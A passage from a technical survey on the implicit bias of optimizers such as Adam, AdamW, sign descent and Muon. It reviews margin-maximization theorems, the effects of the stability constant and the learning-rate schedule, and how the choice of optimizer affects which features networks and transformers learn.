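|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ (gradient descent) | **3.16** | 5 | 3.33 |
| all ones (sign descent) | 3 | **6** | 3 |
| identity (Muon) | 2.83 | 4 | **4** |

A short argument extends this to any separable dataset. Let $\gamma$ be the largest margin in the chosen norm, and let $u$ be a vector of norm 1 that attains it. For the exponential loss,

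$$-u^\top\nabla\mathcal L(w)=\sum_ie^{-w^\top z_i}\,u^\top z_i\ \ge\ \gamma\,\mathcal L(w).$$

To first order, the steepest step of length $\eta$ lowers the loss at least as much as the step $\eta u$, so $\log(1/\mathcal L)$ rises by at least $\gamma\eta$. After steps of total length $S$, every $w^\top z_i$ is at least $\gamma S$ minus a constant and a correction of order $\sum\eta_t^2$. If $w$ starts at zero, its norm is at most $S$. The margin therefore approaches $\gamma$ if $S$ goes to infinity and $\sum\eta_t^2$ grows more slowly than $S$.

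Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) proved such a result for multiclass linear classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss, in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*. With step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, the margin comes within order $\log t/\sqrt t$ of its maximum. Their theorem covers sign descent and spectral descent, the latter being Muon with no momentum and an exact $UV^\top$. Gronich and Vardi also credit them with the result for Muon with momentum.

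### Adam and AdamW

Ordinary momentum keeps gradient descent's Euclidean margin in linear classification, but Adam does not. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam reaches the maximum largest-entry margin with the logistic or exponential loss. Their theorem has several conditions:

- Every gradient uses the full training set.
- The constant $\epsilon$ is zero, and every entry of the initial gradient is nonzero.
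- The averages satisfy $\beta_1\le\beta_2$.
- The step sizes shrink to zero but have an infinite sum.

For step sizes proportional to $t^{-a}$ with $a<2/3$, the gap to the maximum margin shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-a/2}$. Gradient descent with a constant step size approaches its own maximum margin more slowly, at a rate of $1/\log t$.

If sign descent applies weight decay of strength $\lambda$ in the same way as AdamW, one step is

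$$w_{t+1}=(1-\lambda\eta)\,w_t+\lambda\eta\left(-\tfrac1\lambda\operatorname{sign}(g_t)\right).$$

The new weights are an average of the old ones and a corner of the box in which every entry lies between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, recognized this as the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a classical method for minimizing a function over a bounded set. They proved that if full-batch AdamW with $\epsilon=0$ converges, its limit is a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the loss over this box. If the loss is convex, the limit minimizes it over the box. The theorem requires step sizes that never increase and have an infinite sum. It also requires $\beta_1\le\beta_2$, and they give a counterexample without this condition.

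With $\lambda=0.1$ and the signed point $(2,1)$, the limit is $(10,10)$. If no weight reaches the bound, a KKT point is a stationary point of the loss without weight decay. Typical language-model weights are far below 10, so this theorem does not explain why Kobayashi and colleagues found lower ranks with AdamW.

### Homogeneous networks

Gronich and Vardi extended the margin results to homogeneous networks that are smooth in their weights, including deep linear networks but not ReLU networks. The weights approach a KKT point of the margin problem, with weight size measured by the largest entry for Adam and by the largest spectral norm of any layer for Muon. The result also holds, with a mixed norm, for the common practice of training some weights with Muon and the rest with Adam.

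The analysis covers full-batch training in continuous time, with exact orthogonalization for Muon and $\epsilon=0$ for Adam. It also assumes that the weights converge in direction and that the limiting direction has a positive margin. For a network of degree $L$, the learning rate must shrink faster than $t^{1/L-1}$ ($t^{-2/3}$ for three layers), but its integral over time must still be infinite.

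### One example at a time

Using single examples instead of the full training set can change Adam's bias. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, trained a linear classifier on one example per step, in a fixed order. One of their datasets has the signed points

$$(1,1,1,1),\quad(2,2,2,-2),\quad(3,3,-3,-3),\quad(4,-4,4,-4).$$

Full-batch Adam approached the maximum largest-entry margin of 3. One-sample Adam approached the Euclidean solution, which points along $(19,13,11,5)$ and has a largest-entry margin of 2.53.

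The reason is that all entries of each point have the same absolute value. The gradient on one example is a multiple of that example, so $v_t$ is the same for every weight, and dividing by its square root scales every weight's update by the same factor. Baek and colleagues proved convergence to the Euclidean solution for all separable data of this form, assuming the loss goes to zero and the steps shrink like $t^{-a}$ with $2/3<a\le1$. For other data, they analyzed an approximation for $\beta_2$ close to 1. Its limit maximizes the margin in a weighted Euclidean norm, with the weighting determined by the data.

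Sign descent with momentum keeps the largest-entry margin at any batch size if $\beta_1$ is close enough to 1, because it averages gradients over many batches before taking the sign. Normalizing each batch's gradient separately can also change which solution gradient descent reaches. In *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026), normalized gradient descent without momentum reached the Euclidean solution on the full dataset but missed it with batches of 20. Reducing the variance of the batch gradients restored the full-batch result.

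### The stability constant and approximate orthogonalization

A positive $\epsilon$ eventually dominates Adam's denominator, because the gradients go to zero. Adam then behaves like gradient descent and ends at the Euclidean solution. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long this takes for full-batch Adam. With steps proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, updates begin to resemble gradient descent after on the order of $(\log(1/\epsilon))^2$ steps. At that point, the classifier still has nearly the largest-entry margin. The number of steps needed to come close to the Euclidean margin grows like a power of $1/\epsilon$.

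The signed point $(2,1)$ shows why the delay is so long. Suppose $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, the loss is exponential and Adam's averages follow the current gradient. The weights reach about $(6,6)$ before $\epsilon$ matters, when the learning rates have added up to about 6. The learning rates must add up to about $7\times10^{12}$ before $w_1/w_2$ reaches 1.5. The largest-entry margin is therefore the more relevant prediction for full-batch training of ordinary length.

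Muon divides the gradient by its norm plus a similar constant before the Newton–Schulz iterations. In *From Spectral to Frobenius*, Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved that with a positive constant, a fixed number of iterations and a small enough fixed step size, Muon approaches the Frobenius-norm solution in linear classification. By default, Muon uses five iterations and a constant of $10^{-7}$. Each iteration multiplies a very small singular value by about 3.44, so five multiply it by about 485. Once the gradient's norm is far below $2\times10^{-10}$, all singular values are still tiny after the five iterations and keep their original ratios, so the update is proportional to the gradient.

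Setting the constant to zero does not always restore the spectral bias. For the single signed matrix with diagonal entries 2 and 1, one iteration of the simpler cubic version gives a diagonal ratio of 1.57, which lies between the spectral solution's ratio of 1 and the Frobenius solution's ratio of 2. Wu and colleagues recovered the spectral bias by letting the number of iterations grow logarithmically during training. For the polynomial that Muon normally uses, they also had to adjust the constant to the size of the gradient.

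### The learning-rate schedule

Even with full batches and $\epsilon=0$, Adam's bias depends on how quickly the learning rate shrinks. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, replaced the fast decay in their earlier theorem with slower decay or a constant learning rate.

The threshold comes from $v_t$, Adam's running average of squared gradients. If Adam acted like sign descent with steps proportional to $t^{-a}$, the weights would grow like $t^{1-a}$ and the output of a network of degree $L$ like $t^{L(1-a)}$. The loss and gradients would then shrink like $e^{-ct^{L(1-a)}}$ for some constant $c$. But $\sqrt{v_t}$ can shrink by at most a factor of $\sqrt{\beta_2}$ per step. If $L(1-a)>1$, the gradients would eventually shrink faster than $\sqrt{v_t}$ can, so Adam cannot keep acting like sign descent with full-size steps.

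| layers | largest-entry margin | largest-entry margin under an extra condition | no universal margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.5<a<1$ | $0\le a\le0.5$ | $a<0$ |
| 3 | $0.67<a<1$ | $0.17\le a\le0.67$ | $a<0.17$ |
| 4 | $0.75<a<1$ | $0.25\le a\le0.75$ | $a<0.25$ |

The extra condition is that the gradient's direction converges to a vector with no zero entries. A constant learning rate ($a=0$) falls in the last column for three or more layers. In that range, the relative sizes of the entries of $v_t$ converge to values that depend on the training path. Adam then approaches KKT points for a Euclidean norm weighted by those values, so the margin can depend on the initialization.

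Gronich and Vardi proved that no squared norm describes the limit for all runs of a deep linear network. For networks with one neuron per hidden layer, they ruled out every nonconstant function in a much broader class. The theorem assumes that the loss goes to zero and the margin stays above some positive number. If $\beta_2=0.999$, the loss in this range eventually falls by a factor of about $e$ every 2,000 steps, largely regardless of the learning rate.

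### Sign descent in a softmax transformer

*On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a softmax head with separately trained keys and queries, trained value matrices and a fixed final linear layer. Each input consists of a signal token, $y\mu$ with $\mu=(1,0,\dots,0)$, and a sparse Gaussian noise token. The theory requires small initial weights, high dimension and a noise vector with a much larger norm than the signal.

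They divided training into four stages, illustrated by one run:

1. **Steps 0–2.** The values start using the noise to fit the labels.
2. **Steps 2–10.** Queries and keys come to respond to the noise with the same sign. Over 2,000 pairs of a neuron and a training example, agreement rose from 1,035 to 1,967.
3. **Steps 10–40.** The combined response to all the noise vectors determines the signs of the queries' and keys' responses to the signal.
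4. **Steps 40–2,000.** The noise token's attention to the signal token falls exponentially to zero. Later, queries and keys whose responses to the noise had the opposite sign change to match their responses to the signal.

The training loss falls exponentially, but the test loss stays above a fixed level because the model memorizes the noise. Sign descent makes memorization easier by giving rare features the same step size as common ones. Suppose there are 100 training examples and each noise vector has 100 entries of size 0.1 in positions no other example uses. In the first step, starting from zero values and equal attention, gradient descent raises the model's response to the signal 100 times as much as its response to any one noise vector, while sign descent raises the response to each noise vector 10 times as much as the response to the signal.

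Li and colleagues found that Adam behaved similarly to sign descent and concluded that both methods need cleaner data than gradient descent. Their theorem describes how keys and queries change during training, but it does not identify a norm that sign descent minimizes.

### Learning components and heads together

Muon removes the stages that small initial weights produce under gradient flow. In the earlier two-layer linear example with target singular values 4 and 1, if the initial weights are tiny and aligned, every singular value of both layers grows at speed 1 under idealized Muon. Both components of the product then grow like $t^2$, so the smaller one reaches its target at $t=1$ and the larger one at $t=2$.

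*To Use or not to Use Muon* extends this to linear attention on in-context regression. In each head, the value, key and query weights all grow linearly, so their product grows like $t^3$. For long inputs, a head that learns a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ finishes in time proportional to $\lambda^{-1/3}$. With eigenvalues from 0.4 to 0.1, the slowest head takes about 1.6 times as long as the fastest. Under gradient flow from weights of 0.01, the corresponding escape times differed by a factor of 16. The proof assumes exact orthogonalization, no momentum, infinitely small steps, one head per input dimension and weights that start aligned with the data.

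Simultaneous learning can also change the final solution. In one experiment, a linear network connected seven input sources to seven output sources through a shared hidden layer. The task was the same for all 49 combinations of sources, but training used only 14. Stochastic gradient descent learned a hidden layer of approximately rank 4 that worked on the unseen combinations. Idealized Muon also fit the training data perfectly, but its hidden layer had a higher effective rank and failed on the unseen combinations.

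Another experiment trained a two-layer softmax transformer, with two heads per layer, to continue sequences that counted around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. After training with stochastic gradient descent, the model predicted sequences with steps of −2, which were not in the training data, almost as well as those with steps of 2. The model trained with full Muon did poorly on steps of −2 and used its heads more equally.

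### Which features the optimizer uses

Learning weaker features earlier can also help. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied two-layer ReLU networks trained on data with three Gaussian clusters. They proved that gradient flow aligns all neurons with one input coordinate and learns a linear boundary, while sign descent uses two coordinates and learns a bent boundary, which can have a lower test error. The proof assumes unlimited data, a linear loss and fixed output weights.

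Their experiments compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent on data containing an easy but misleading feature:

| test | stochastic gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| digits with the colored patch switched, accuracy | 66.6% | 86% |
| digit–object images, worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| same images after retraining the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Boolean features, accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |

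In the digit–object images, the object always determined the label, while the digit matched the label in 95% of training examples. The higher accuracy after retraining the last layer suggests that Adam had learned more about the objects.

Adam's advantage depends on the strength of the misleading feature. *To Use or not to Use Muon* describes an experiment on digit images with an extra pixel whose position reveals the label. When the pixel was faint, stochastic gradient descent relied mostly on the digit and reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel. When the pixel was brighter, Muon reached the higher peak accuracy. Stochastic gradient descent learns the strongest feature first, which helps only if that feature also predicts the label on new data.

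### What remains unproved for separate keys and queries

The theorem for homogeneous networks suggests a conjecture about late training with fixed token scores, although it does not cover a softmax head. Once attention has concentrated on certain tokens, the loss depends on exponentials of the margins by which their logits exceed the others, and these margins are homogeneous of degree 2 in $K$ and $Q$. Each optimizer might therefore favor keys and queries that are small in its own norm.

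For Muon, the relevant size is the larger of the spectral norms of $K$ and $Q$. If $K$ and $Q$ have enough columns, the smallest possible value of this size for a given product $W=KQ^\top$ is the square root of the spectral norm of $W$. Unlike the nuclear norm, the spectral norm does not favor low rank, because raising the smaller singular values to match the largest one does not change it.

The earlier example with two inputs, whose token differences were $(1,0.5)$ and $(1,-0.5)$, gives the following smallest solutions.

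| measure of $K$ and $Q$ | smallest solution $W$ | singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norms (gradient descent) | $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ | 1.41 and 0 |
| largest entry (Adam) | $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ | 1.41 and 0 |
| larger spectral norm (Muon) | $\begin{pmatrix}0.67&0.67\\0.67&-0.67\end{pmatrix}$ | 0.94 and 0.94 |

These are the best solutions for each norm, but training has not been proven to reach them. A proof would have to show that attention settles on fixed tokens and that the directions of $K$ and $Q$ converge. Even then, a KKT point need not be the smallest solution. For Adam, the learning-rate results suggest that the outcome would also depend on whether the steps shrink faster than $1/\sqrt t$. Small batches and approximate orthogonalization could also change the outcome. Theory for Muon in transformers is only beginning to appear, for example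 in *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (2026).
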